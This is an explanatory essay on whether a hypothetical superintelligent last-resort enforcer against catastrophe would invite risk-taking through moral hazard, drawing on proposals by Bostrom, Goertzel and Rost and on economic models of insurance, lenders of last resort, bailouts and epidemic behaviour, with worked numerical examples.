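# Moral hazard under a last-resort enforcer: does a guarantee against catastrophe invite risk?

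## What is a backstop enforcer, and why might its guarantee invite risk?

A backstop enforcer is an authority that leaves people, firms and states alone until a catastrophe threatens, and then acts to stop it. No such authority exists. The idea comes from writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything. Some writers on the subject want protection against engineered plagues, runaway machines or world war without a government that runs everybody's life. A superintelligent machine that seldom acted might make that possible.

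But the enforcer also leaves people free to be careless, and those who trust it to stop every disaster have less reason to avoid causing one. Economists call this moral hazard and have studied it for decades in insurance and banking, where someone else also stands ready to cover losses.

### Proposals for an enforcer

The broadest version of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify. The machine need not behave like a large bureaucracy. Those living under it might hardly notice it from day to day, because it could act "merely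 as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing their security and leaving them to pursue their own goals.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers cannot. The drawbacks he lists are the damage a bad singleton would do (no rival state could overtake it or take in its emigrants), the extra bureaucracy, and the danger of trying to create one by force. He does not list carelessness among people who live under a good singleton.

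Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, sketched a busier guardian. The "AI Nanny" that Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes would stand about as far above humans as humans stand above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include

- strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
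- mandates to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its work;
- a mandate to listen to thoughtful humans who suspect that it has misread its goals;
- a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Much of this goes beyond a backstop, since an authority that sets out to abolish scarcity hardly leaves people alone. The list also omits any consequences for whoever makes an intervention necessary. A team that builds a forbidden machine will presumably lose the machine, but Goertzel does not settle whether it loses anything else. That omission matters because the Nanny is meant to give humanity time to "grow up", which would not happen if people spent those two centuries learning to leave the worrying to somebody else.

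Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives one reason to want an enforcer. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial and some have had mixed effects, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everybody condemns, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. Motives also vary so widely that some people would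 destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The general remedy combines strong global governance with preventive policing, in which states monitor their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In Bostrom's most intensive example, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity, and an officer may then ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone. Wearers are arrested or otherwise penalized only if they ignore repeated warnings. States might instead build such a system in advance and keep it on standby. This option comes closest to a backstop, though Bostrom grants that even a standby system would make oppression more likely.

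Bostrom writes that with both remedies in place, it would be safe to continue scientific and technological development even if the hypothesis is true. People who accept that assurance will probably develop more new technologies. This is a benefit of the scheme as long as they remain as careful as before. If they become less careful, they will undo some of the safety that the policing provides.

Moral hazard concerns the laboratories, companies and governments that would hate a catastrophe but stand to gain from running some risk of one. It does not concern the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who want the catastrophe, because a promise that somebody will stop them does not encourage them.

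Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a more exact specification, without proposing that anybody build it. A system far more capable than any human institution holds authority over a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks or checking treaty compliance. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role, and must reauthorize it at intervals. Rost doubts that such an arrangement could be legitimate or accountable, even assuming that the system tries to fulfil its mandate. Moral hazard depends on the same assumption, because people would not take more risks under a guarantor they expected to harm them.

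### Moral hazard

Fire insurance is the standard example of moral hazard. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Kenneth Arrow (1963) explained that insurance would ideally cover only events outside the buyer's control. Real events rarely meet that condition. A householder may have little control over whether a fire breaks out, but carelessness makes one more likely, and arson is possible.

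Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and spending $500 a year on alarms and wiring lowers the yearly chance of its burning down by 0.2 percentage points. The precaution saves an average of $600 a year in fire losses, so an uninsured owner who compares the two amounts will pay for it. A fully insured owner whose premium stays the same either way will not, because it would save them nothing. Insurers can respond with coinsurance, which leaves part of each loss with the customer. In this example, however, the owner would have to bear more than five-sixths of the loss before the precaution was worth paying for, which would leave little insurance.

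Arrow still thought the case for insurance overwhelming. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that full cover may be the wrong aim once people respond to it. In a passage reprinted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, he attributed insured patients' greater use of medical care to "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy", since each patient's extra use raises costs for all the other policyholders and no single patient has much reason to hold back. Arrow agreed that Pauly had made the point convincingly. Despite its name, moral hazard does not imply bad character. A conscientious laboratory director could show it by spending the safety budget where it seems to do the most good.

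Some writers on AI use "moral hazard" in a different sense. *Moral hazards in AGI development*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term for the temptation of those who direct a powerful AI to use it for ends the rest of us would call bad, such as "declaring themselves God-Emperors". The economists' sense, which concerns those under the AI's protection rather than those who direct it, has also reached AI research. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on authorization in systems of several AI agents, examines whether an agent that can easily undo its mistakes will try less hard to avoid them. It proposes keeping the recovery mechanism but lowering the reputation score of any agent whose failure triggers it.

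### Lenders of last resort and central bank puts

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so even a sound bank cannot repay them all on the same day. In a panic they all ask for their money, and other banks, fearing for themselves, stop lending. A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends when nobody else will. In *Lombard Street*, Walter Bagehot (1873) argued that it should lend quickly and as much as the public asks for, but only against good security and at a very high rate of interest. He thought that refusing a borrower with good security would spread alarm, and that the high rate would work as a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" and deter those who did not need the money.

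Bagehot was writing after the panic of 1866, when Overend and Gurney failed and the Bank of England, with £5.8 million in its reserve, advanced £13 million within days. The Bank had never formally accepted any duty to do this, but bankers could infer a guarantee from its conduct, and the *Economist* wrote that the Bank would act again in similar circumstances. One of the Bank's directors, a Mr Hankey, called this "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world". He objected to the Bank keeping cash ready for bankers who had tied up their own. Bagehot answered that nobody else in the country held a large store of unused cash, so the Bank had to lend in a panic whether or not the arrangement was wise. The promise of help weakens the reason to prepare, but withholding help once a panic has begun may be ruinous.

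A central bank put is a looser kind of guarantee. In finance, a put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, which limits the owner's loss if the market falls. Investors who speak of a "Fed put" mean that the US Federal Reserve will ease monetary policy after a sharp fall in share prices, limiting their losses as a free put option would. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) found a pattern that fits this belief. According to NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, a 10 per cent fall in the stock market since 1994 has predicted a cut in the Federal Reserve's interest rate of 0.32 percentage points at its next meeting and 1.27 points after a year. Rising markets do not predict increases. Officials knew that easy policy after a crisis might encourage risk-taking,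 but this concern seems to have had little effect on their decisions.

Investors can believe in a guarantee that nobody has offered. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found little sign that the Federal Reserve reacted to share prices more than their effect on expected growth warranted. In June 2026, holders of AI shares were hoping for a "Warsh put" from Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's new head. That month, Bu Shuqing's *Will There Be a "Warsh Put"?* (2026) reported the view that the earlier "Greenspan put" had been a myth. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in 2001 as the dot-com bubble burst, but shares kept falling for almost two years. A mistaken belief in a guarantee can be worse than a correct one, because investors take the extra risk and then nobody covers their losses.

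An AI laboratory that expects a backstop enforcer to step in before an experiment gets out of hand may spend less on containment. A government that expects the same may regulate the laboratory less strictly, and a rival may hurry to keep up. The enforcer then faces more emergencies because of the guarantee, and it may fail in one of them. Whether the world is more dangerous than it would be without an enforcer depends on how strongly people respond to the guarantee and how often the enforcer fails.

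### Insurer, rescuer and enforcer

An insurer pays for a loss after it happens, so the house still burns but the owner gets money. A rescuer prevents some or all of the loss, as a lifeboat crew does for a sailor who went out in bad weather. Both reduce the loss that the risk-taker can expect. The analogy is imperfect because an enforcer can stop the catastrophe for everyone else without reducing the risk-taker's own expected loss.

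If a laboratory is about to lose control of a dangerous system, the enforcer could halt the experiment, repair the fault and hand everything back, and the laboratory would lose nothing. It could instead destroy the system, and the laboratory would lose years of work. It could also add a fine or bar those responsible from the field. All three responses protect the public equally, but a director deciding how much to spend on safety would face very different consequences under each. Bostrom's camera tags are closer to the lenient response, since a wearer who stops when told to only has to give up the plan.

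By preventing a catastrophe, the enforcer unavoidably removes one of the laboratory's reasons for care, the fear that its own staff might be killed. A penalty would have to make up for this. But most of the harm would have fallen on strangers, and if the laboratory already gave little weight to strangers, the guarantee cannot reduce its concern for them by much.

A penalty that is too harsh or too easy to trigger can also cause overdeterrence, in which people give up worthwhile work for fear that the enforcer will stop or punish them. Bostrom notes a milder form, in which people who believe everything they do is recorded may become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

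All the evidence on these questions is by analogy, because nobody has observed people living under a superintelligent enforcer, and Rost finds no established literature that addresses such a role directly. Studies of banks, allies, rescue services and the like can show how people respond to human guarantors, whose abilities are close to their own. Legislators can judge whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, and can replace its leaders if it is not. But they might have no comparable way to judge the reliability of a far more capable enforcer, so they might not be able to tell whether they trusted it too much.

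An enforcer with good surveillance may also have an advantage over insurers, who face moral hazard largely because they cannot see how careful their customers are. The enforcer could observe this. But a backstop enforcer, by definition, leaves ordinary carelessness alone until a catastrophe threatens, so its surveillance would make people more careful only if its mandate let it charge them afterwards for the carelessness it had observed.

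## When does a guarantee raise the chance of catastrophe, and when only the amount of risk-taking?

A guarantee may lead people to take more risk and still prevent more catastrophes than it causes, because the enforcer stops some crises. An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on.

### One laboratory and one enforcer

Suppose a laboratory chooses how dangerous its experiments will be this year. Let x be the chance that they lead to a crisis, such as a loss of control over a dangerous system. The laboratory gains 12x − 10x² from running that risk, whether in money, discoveries or a lead over its rivals. This gain rises more and more slowly as x increases, and peaks at x = 0.6.

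If the crisis becomes a catastrophe, the laboratory itself loses an amount L, which is 8 to begin with. An enforcer stops a crisis with probability q and charges the laboratory nothing for doing so. A catastrophe therefore takes both a crisis and a failure by the enforcer, and its chance is x(1 − q). The laboratory knows q, and chooses x to get the most out of

12x − 10x² − 8x(1 − q)

A little more risk adds to the gain at a rate of 12 − 20x and to the expected loss at a rate of 8(1 − q). The laboratory does best where the two rates are equal, which is at

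x = 0.2 + 0.4q

and the chance of catastrophe is then (0.2 + 0.4q)(1 − q).

| Chance that the enforcer stops a crisis (q) | Risk the laboratory takes (x) | Chance of catastrophe if x had stayed at 0.2 | Actual chance of catastrophe | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 15% | 22.5% | 150% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 5% | 12.5% | 50% |
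| 0.9 | 0.56 | 2% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.596 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |

The offset is the share of a safety gain that is lost because people respond by taking more risk. An enforcer with q = 0.25 would have lowered the danger by 5 percentage points if the laboratory had not changed its behavior. Because the laboratory takes more risk, the danger instead rises by 2.5 points, which is an offset of 150 percent.

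In this example, a weak backstop is worse than none. The danger peaks at q = 0.25 and returns to its no-backstop level at q = 0.5. A strong backstop greatly lowers the danger, even though the laboratory takes almost three times as much risk as it would without one.

But at q = 0.9 the laboratory causes a crisis in more than half of all years. The residual risk, the chance of a catastrophe because the backstop fails, is 5.6 per cent a year. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 44 per cent, compared with 89 per cent without the enforcer.

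### The general condition

The chance of catastrophe is the risk taken multiplied by the enforcer's failure rate, 1 − q. A guarantee raises that chance only if risk-taking grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If the enforcer halves the failure rate, for instance, the chance rises only if risk-taking more than doubles. In the example, going from no enforcer to q = 0.25 divides the failure rate by 1.33 but multiplies the risk by 1.5, so the chance of catastrophe rises. Going from no enforcer to q = 0.9 divides the failure rate by 10 and multiplies the risk by only 2.8, so the chance falls even though people take more risk.

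This holds whatever the formula for the laboratory's gains. It also limits the damage that moral hazard can do. Even a laboratory certain to cause a crisis cannot make a catastrophe more likely than the enforcer's failure rate. If the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent without the enforcer, an enforcer that stops more than 80 per cent of crises must reduce that chance, however recklessly the laboratory behaves. If the chance was one in a thousand, the enforcer would have to fail in fewer than one in a thousand crises to give the same assurance.

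Epidemiologists have applied the same arithmetic to PrEP, a drug that people take before exposure to HIV to avoid infection. Some doctors feared that people taking it would stop using condoms. In *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues (2017) calculated how far sex workers in Johannesburg could cut their condom use while on PrEP before their risk of infection exceeded what it had been without the drug. Suppose PrEP is only 35 per cent effective, as it might be for a woman who often forgets to take it. If she had used condoms 90 per cent of the time, she could reduce her use by only 17 per cent before her risk rose, but if she had used them 30 per cent of the time, she could stop altogether. The woman who used condoms more often can cut back less because her risk was low to begin with, so a small lapse increases it by a large proportion.

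Careful laboratories are in the same position. If the laboratory in the example stood to lose 10 in a catastrophe instead of 8, it would choose x = 0.1 without an enforcer. An enforcer would then have to stop more than 80 per cent of crises to reduce the danger, and one that stopped only 40 per cent (q = 0.4) would raise it from 10 to 18 per cent. If the laboratory stood to lose 6 or less, no enforcer, however weak, would raise the danger. A weak enforcer raises the danger only when the laboratory would otherwise choose a risk below 0.3, which is half the 0.6 it would choose if it lost nothing in a catastrophe.

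Dasaratha (2020), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, finds a similar threshold for epidemics. People in this model choose how much to go out, with the same diminishing returns as the laboratory gets from risk. Making the virus slightly less contagious encourages them to go out more, but this raises the infection rate only when they have cut their activity to less than half its normal level. They cut back that much only if the disease is both severe and widespread. In a rough calibration to Covid-19, the condition never held for a virus as contagious as the original strain, but it did hold around the peak for one as contagious as the delta variant.

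The outcome also depends on how quickly the gains from risk diminish. If the laboratory gained 24x − 40x², it would still choose x = 0.2 without an enforcer, but an enforcer with q = 0.25 would raise its choice only to 0.225, and the danger would fall to about 17 per cent. Hause's model of accidents in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (2006) uses a "coefficient of diminishing returns" to measure how much of a safety measure's benefit people cancel at the margin. Hause also finds that a stronger dislike of risk makes the offset relatively larger, which fits the pattern that those who were holding back the most have the most restraint to give up.

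Modellers who assume a change in behaviour can get either result. For a vaccine that is 40 per cent effective, *Modeling HIV Vaccines in Brazil* projects that new infections would fall by 73 per cent if nobody's behaviour changed, and by 42 per cent if vaccinated people gradually used condoms less. If half of the vaccinated people at medium or high risk immediately stopped using condoms, infections would rise by 8.5 per cent. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI laboratories, a faster race cancels 26–34 per cent of the gain from more effective safety work. None of these figures is evidence of what people do, which has to be measured.

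### False confidence

So far the laboratory has known how good the enforcer is. Suppose it believes the enforcer stops 90 per cent of crises, but the enforcer really stops 50 per cent. The laboratory chooses x = 0.56, as it would if its belief were true, and half of the resulting crises become catastrophes. The danger is 28 per cent, higher than with no enforcer or at any point in the table. With a laboratory this confident, the enforcer has to stop at least 64 per cent of crises to bring the danger back to 20 per cent. If the guarantee is imaginary, as the "Greenspan put" was on some accounts, the danger is 56 per cent.

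The opposite mistake, underestimating q, is safer. If the laboratory believes q is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it chooses x = 0.4 and the danger is 4 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent if it knew the truth. But it also passes up risks that would have been worth taking from its own point of view.

False confidence can also spread from people with good protection to people without it. Full circumcision partly protects men against HIV, but many men in Papua New Guinea have had some other cut to the foreskin. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* assumes that a lengthwise cut is on average only 20 per cent effective. In its model, a programme to circumcise 30 per cent of uncut men would avert 11,200 infections over twenty years. But if all men with any kind of cut used condoms 10 per cent less, there would be 4,120 more infections than without the programme. A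 last-resort enforcer might create similar false confidence if it were excellent at stopping engineered plagues but mediocre at stopping financial or military crises, and people trusted it equally with all of them.

Even a perfect record would do little to correct such a mistake. An enforcer that has stopped ten crises out of ten might have a success rate of 99 per cent, but an enforcer with a rate of 80 per cent would still have about a one in nine chance of the same record.

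### When others bear the loss

The laboratory has so far cared only about its own loss, L. The world's loss from a catastrophe would be far larger, and the laboratory's response to a guarantee depends heavily on how much of that loss it bears.

Suppose the laboratory bears only 2 of the loss. Without an enforcer it chooses x = 0.50, and the danger is 50 per cent. An enforcer with q = 0.9 raises x only to 0.59, because the laboratory was already ignoring most of the loss. The danger falls to 5.9 per cent, and the offset is only 2 per cent.

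Anyone too poor to pay for the harm they might do is in roughly this laboratory's position. Lawyers call such people "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 as if it would cost $30,000. An electricity company with assets of a hundred million dollars might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions, and then spend too little on making it safe. In Shavell's model, an actor who must pay for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough, and takes more care as they grow. An actor with too few assets is also unlikely to insure itself fully, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to bear. For the person with $30,000, that part would be seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover.

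Large companies have the same problem when the harm is large enough. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insolvency limits what any firm can lose, but for firms with considerable assets this matters only in large catastrophes. Those are the cases a backstop enforcer exists for. (Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes.) An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, describes the extreme case as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The expert argues that AI developers could gain trillions of dollars from a technology that might cause human extinction, and that nobody would be left to hold them liable if it did.

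The argument is right about money, but the developers would also die in a catastrophe. If they fear this enough, their L is high, they are already holding back, and a guarantee could make them much less cautious. If they mostly think about the company's value, or believe a rival would build the machine anyway, their L is low and a guarantee would change little. A backstop would therefore worsen behaviour most among the developers who are most careful without it.

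Making laboratories pay for more of the harm reduces the danger much less when an enforcer is likely to prevent a catastrophe. In the example, raising L from 2 to 8 lowers the danger from 50 to 20 per cent without an enforcer, but only from 5.9 to 5.6 per cent under an enforcer with q = 0.9. A laboratory that expects the enforcer to prevent nearly every catastrophe will not worry much about having to pay for one. To affect its behaviour, a charge would have to apply whenever a crisis occurred, whether or not the enforcer stopped it.

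The person taking the risk can also gain even when catastrophe becomes more likely. With L at 8 and q at 0.25, the laboratory's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so it accepts the extra danger. But the rest of the world also faces a chance of catastrophe 2.5 percentage points higher. If a catastrophe would do it more than 20 units of harm, measured in the same units as the laboratory's payoff, its expected loss is greater than the laboratory's gain.

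Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, show that this is a general pattern. In one of their examples, a better treatment makes a disease 10 per cent less harmful. People then take fewer precautions, and their chance of falling ill rises from 20 to 30 per cent. They are still better off, because the precautions they dropped were a greater burden to them than the extra illness. That result depends on nobody's carelessness affecting anyone else. Otherwise, better protection can leave everyone worse off. Hoy and Polborn find this possible, for example, with an immunization that works fully for some people and not at all for others, when nobody knows which group they are in. An enforcer that stops a crisis with probability q offers much the same kind of protection.

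### What the example leaves out

The example has only one laboratory, and several might encourage one another to take risks. In standard models of epidemics, a free and safe vaccine cannot make anybody worse off, even if it is only partly effective, because people would not take on more partners if each additional partner had become more dangerous, as the economist Michael Kremer explained in 1996. *Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone* (Talamàs and Vohra, 2020) shows that this can fail when people choose whom to meet. Suppose there are two couples, Ann and Bob, and Chloé and Dane. If Ann and Dane also become partners, an infection in one couple can already reach the other, so Bob and Chloé add less risk by becoming partners too. A vaccine that makes transmission slightly less likely can turn separate couples into groups of four. In the paper's numerical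 illustration, everyone's chance of infection then jumps from about a third to nearly a half, and the benefit of extra partners does not make up for it.

Laboratories may reason similarly. Once a rival's experiments could destroy everyone, a laboratory adds less to its own danger by running similar experiments than it would if it were the only one. A guarantee that tempts one laboratory to start could then lead others to follow. Dasaratha finds the same tendency in epidemics, where people respond more strongly to a change in risk if going out is more attractive when others go out too.

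The example also treats the enforcer as a substitute for care, but not all protection is. Hoy and Polborn contrast rumble strips with better brakes. Rumble strips wake a driver who drifts off the road, which makes rest breaks seem less necessary, while better brakes may be most useful to a driver who is paying attention. An enforcer that could stop a crisis only if the laboratory kept good records and raised the alarm early would be more like the brakes, and might encourage care.

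All catastrophes in the example are equally bad, and the enforcer either stops one completely or does nothing. An enforcer that only limited the damage might have quite different effects. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) suggests that rules increase the harm to others if they reduce the loss from each accident, but decrease that harm if they reduce the number of accidents. The example also omits penalties, which could reverse many of the results, since a laboratory penalized heavily for every crisis might take less risk than it would with no enforcer.

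Finally, a last-resort enforcer does not stop harms short of catastrophe. If minor accidents rise in proportion to x, an enforcer with q = 0.9 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 5.6 per cent but nearly triples the number of minor accidents.

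## Can a guarantee make actors more careful?

The laboratory in the last section weighed one year's gain against one catastrophe. Most organisations also have a future to protect. The owners of a bank with a licence and loyal customers can expect decades of profits, all of which they lose if the bank fails. A guarantee that makes these profits more secure also makes them worth more, which gives the owners a reason to be more careful. Economists call this the value effect. It works against moral hazard, and in some models of banking it is the stronger of the two.

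### Rescue after outside shocks

In *Bank Bailouts* (1999, published as a journal article in 2003), Levy Yeyati and Cordella studied a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as a bad shock to the whole economy. They found that the promise's value effect, which makes banks more careful because they have more to lose by failing, outweighs its moral hazard.

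An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank can lend carefully and make a profit of 10 a year, or lend recklessly and make 14. Four years in ten are bad, and in a bad year every bank fails unless the central bank rescues it. In a normal year a careful bank always survives, but a reckless one fails one time in five. The owners collect each year's profit before they learn whether the bank has survived, and they value next year's profit at 90 per cent of the same profit now. If s is the bank's chance of surviving each year, the bank is worth its yearly profit divided by (1 − 0.9s).

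| When the central bank rescues | Yearly survival, careful / reckless | Value if careful | Value if reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% / 48% | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| In bad years only | 100% / 88% | 100 | 67.3 |
| After every failure | 100% / 100% | 100 | 140 |

With no rescue, the bank will probably fail within two years however carefully it lends, so the owners take the higher profit from reckless lending while they can. If the central bank rescues the bank only in bad years, careful lending can prevent the remaining failures. The owners then have a much more valuable business to lose, so they lend carefully. If the central bank rescues the bank after every failure, the business is secure whatever the owners do, and they go back to reckless lending.

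This is why the rescue must depend on events that the bank cannot control. A central bank that rescued banks only in normal years would make reckless lending more attractive than it is with no rescue. The central bank only needs to recognise a bad year and keep its promise to let banks fail in normal ones. It does not need to know how carefully each bank has lent.

The result can fail if the owners are so impatient that they value next year's profit at less than about 77 per cent of this year's. They would then lend recklessly even with rescue in bad years. The result is also weaker if care helps in bad years too. Suppose a careful bank could survive half of the bad years unaided, and its owners valued next year's profit at 70 per cent of this year's. They would lend carefully with no guarantee, but recklessly if guaranteed rescue in bad years.

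In *Country Insurance* (2004), Cordella and Levy Yeyati apply the idea to governments that may need a rescue from the International Monetary Fund. In their model, a government chooses how much effort to put into reforms that make a debt crisis less likely. A crisis would spoil much of the reward for reform, so insurance against crises can encourage effort. But a crisis also harms the government directly, for example by driving it from office, and insurance removes that threat. If the direct harm is very low, the government makes the most effort when insurance covers every crisis. If the harm is in a middle range, it makes the most effort when insurance pays only after bad outside shocks. If the harm is very high, it makes the most effort with no insurance, like the careful laboratory in the last section.

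The value effect is also stronger in other models when the outside world is more dangerous. In Lucchetta, Moretto and Parigi (2018), *Systematic Risk, Bank Moral Hazard, and Bailouts*, a bank makes an effort at the start to prevent its loans from failing right away. Its income then fluctuates for reasons nobody controls, and the government covers shortfalls for a time. More generous support increases the bank's effort if the fluctuations are large, because the bank has to get started before it can benefit from the rescues, but reduces its effort if they are small. However, the bank makes its effort only once, so the rescues cannot make it slacken later.

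Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, in *Bailouts and systemic insurance* (2014), consider a bank that other banks' failures could bring down. They compare it to a passenger on a risky flight, who has more reason to eat healthily if a parachute makes survival likely. In their model, a promise of rescue makes banks more careful if the risk of contagion is high and rescued banks get to keep little.

### The same loans, but less cash

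In the model in Repullo (2005), *Liquidity, Risk-Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort*, having a lender of last resort does not lead banks to take more risk, at least in their choice of loans. By contrast, the economist Robert Solow wrote in 1982 that it could "hardly be doubted" that banks take more risk when they have a credible lender of last resort.

The bank in this model takes insured deposits and chooses p, the chance that its loans succeed. Safer loans pay less when they succeed. In Repullo's numerical version, loans return 3 − 2p² per unit lent if they succeed and nothing if they fail. Some depositors then withdraw early, at random. If the bank has too little cash to pay them, it must close unless the central bank lends to it. The central bank cannot see p, so it bases its decision on the size of the shortfall and an imperfect inspection of the loans.

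The owners make a profit only if the bank survives the withdrawals and the loans then succeed. Their expected profit is therefore the chance of surviving, multiplied by the loans' chance of success, p, multiplied by what is left after they repay the depositors. A lender of last resort raises the chance of surviving by the same proportion whichever p the bank has chosen, so the most profitable p does not change. In Repullo's example the loans succeed 59 per cent of the time, with or without the lender.

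The bank holds less cash, however, because it can borrow in an emergency. Its liquid assets fall from 23 to 11 per cent of its balance sheet, and the chance that withdrawals exceed its cash rises from 29 to 42 per cent. The lender covers enough of these shortfalls to make the owners slightly more likely to profit (44 per cent, up from 42). By the arithmetic of the last section, a backstop that caused this increase in shortfalls would have to stop more than about 31 per cent of crises to do any good.

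Cordella and Levy Yeyati similarly found that insurance tends to discourage reforms that make a crisis less severe and encourage those whose benefits are greatest if no crisis comes.

Repullo also found that a penalty rate makes the bank choose riskier loans. Only a successful bank pays the interest, because a failed one has nothing to pay it with. The penalty reduces the reward for success without making failure worse, so the owners choose loans that succeed less often but pay more when they do. In the simplest version of the model, in which the bank has no capital or cash of its own, a charge worth 20 per cent of deposits would lower the chance of success from 58 to 55 per cent. Making the owners put in more of their own money has the opposite effect, since they lose it if the loans fail.

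These results depend on the bank choosing its loans before the crisis and being unable to switch to riskier ones once it has the central bank's money. Repullo defends this assumption by arguing that a lender would watch such a bank closely. The results also depend on depositors doing nothing to discipline the bank. If uninsured depositors could see how risky the loans were and demanded more interest from a riskier bank, the bank would choose safer loans. A lender of last resort might then undo that discipline.

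### The dispute over Bagehot's penalty rate

The traditional case for Bagehot's high rate is that it deters banks from borrowing when they do not need the money and encourages them to keep more cash so that they will not need emergency loans. The economist Stanley Fischer argued in 1999 that a lender of last resort should impose costs on those who have made mistakes, and that a penalty rate is one way to do it.

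Castiglionesi and Wagner (2012), in *Turning Bagehot on his head*, reply that this works only if banks always remain solvent, with assets worth more than their debts. Under Bagehot's rule, the central bank lends at a penalty to a solvent bank that has run short of cash, and lets an insolvent one fail. Suppose a solvent bank is worth 10 to its owners and a failed one is worth nothing. If the penalty costs 3, a solvent bank that runs short is worth only 7. The owners now have more reason to avoid running short of cash, but if they expect to run short anyway, they have less reason to stay solvent. Castiglionesi and Wagner derive the condition under which the second effect is larger, and find that plausible cases meet it.

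In the model in Freixas, Parigi and Rochet (2003), *The Lender of Last Resort*, a bank will check its borrowers properly only if it is worth enough more solvent than insolvent. The difference must be at least the cost of checking divided by the resulting fall in the chance of insolvency. Suppose checking costs 0.9 and makes insolvency 10 percentage points less likely. The difference must then be at least 9, so a bank worth 10 when solvent and nothing when insolvent will check its borrowers. If the solvent bank runs short of cash half the time and pays a penalty of 3 whenever it does, it is worth only 8.5 on average, and it will stop checking. Freixas and colleagues note that other banks may charge very high interest in a crisis, which has the same effect as a penalty. They find that when the main worry is that banks will not check their borrowers, the central bank may have to lend more cheaply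 than the market.

Bagehot's argument has more support in models where the problem is a shortage of cash. In *Banking Panics and the Lender of Last Resort in a Monetary Economy* (Matsuoka and Watanabe, 2019), banks hold only cash when there is no lender of last resort. With one, they also invest in long-term assets, which they can pledge for emergency loans. Panics become more likely, but people are better off overall because panics do less damage. Banks may also choose risky assets over safe ones, since they do not bear the full loss if the assets fail. Raising the lending rate can make panics rarer, as Bagehot would have expected, but it can also push banks from safe assets into risky ones.

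In Repullo's model, by contrast, a penalty rate reduces even the bank's holdings of cash. The central bank in that model cares about its own income, so earning more interest makes it more willing to lend, and the bank relies on it more. Eijffinger and Nijskens (2011), in *Complementing Bagehot*, also find that a central bank's emergency lending creates moral hazard, in a model where a bank left to itself keeps too much cash but monitors its loans too little.

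The traditional case is therefore reasonably strong when the aim is to get banks to hold cash, as long as the lender does not profit from the penalty, but much weaker when the aim is to get them to make safe loans. The two problems are hard to separate in practice because, as Freixas and Parigi (2019) point out in *Lender of Last Resort*, a central bank may be unable to tell a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. A penalty can also discourage banks from asking for help. Goodhart and Lastra, in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, argue that strict penalties can make emergency lending unworkable, and that the central bank should impose penalties and publish borrowers' names only after the support has been in place for a time.

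### When banks choose their own capital

Guarantees can also encourage care by making it cheaper for a bank to borrow. Creditors who expect a rescue accept a lower interest rate, so the owners keep more of the profit when loans succeed and have more reason to make sure they do. *Bail-in vs. Bailout* (Pandolfi, 2018) describes the reverse case, in which creditors who expect to bear losses when a bank gets into trouble charge higher interest, and the banker has less reason to monitor loans.

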